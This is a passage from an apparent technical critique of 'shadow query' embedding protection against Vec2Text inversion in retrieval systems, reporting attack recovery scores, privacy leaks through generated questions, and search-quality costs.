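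They attacked the system with Vec2Text on ten collections, after cutting each document to 32 tokens. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which scores single-word overlap from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.91 without protection, 0.40 with noise of 0.01, and 0.27 with shadow queries. An attacker who knew the whole method and tried to piece together each document's shadow queries reached 0.34.

These scores overstate how much the method hides. The shadow queries had an average overlap of 0.28 with their documents, so an attacker who recovered every shadow query perfectly would score about 0.28, almost the same as the attack did. The low score may mean only that one short question contains few of a document's words. Vec2Text recovers short questions best, and a document's ten questions together contained 48 to 80 percent of its words, depending on the collection.

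A single question can also reveal private information. One of Feng and colleagues' examples asks whether an excess of a certain protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma, which is most of what a reader would want to know about the study. A shadow query for a discharge letter might name both the patient and the disease. An operator could tell the language model to leave out such details, but then searches for those details would be less likely to find the letter.

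The effect on search was small for most collections. The NDCG score rose from 0.24 to 0.28 for scientific claims and fell from 0.41 to 0.34 for counterarguments, the worst case. The operator has to run a language model once on every document and store ten times as many embeddings. Shadow queries don't protect the people who search, because each real question still reaches the host as an ordinary embedding.
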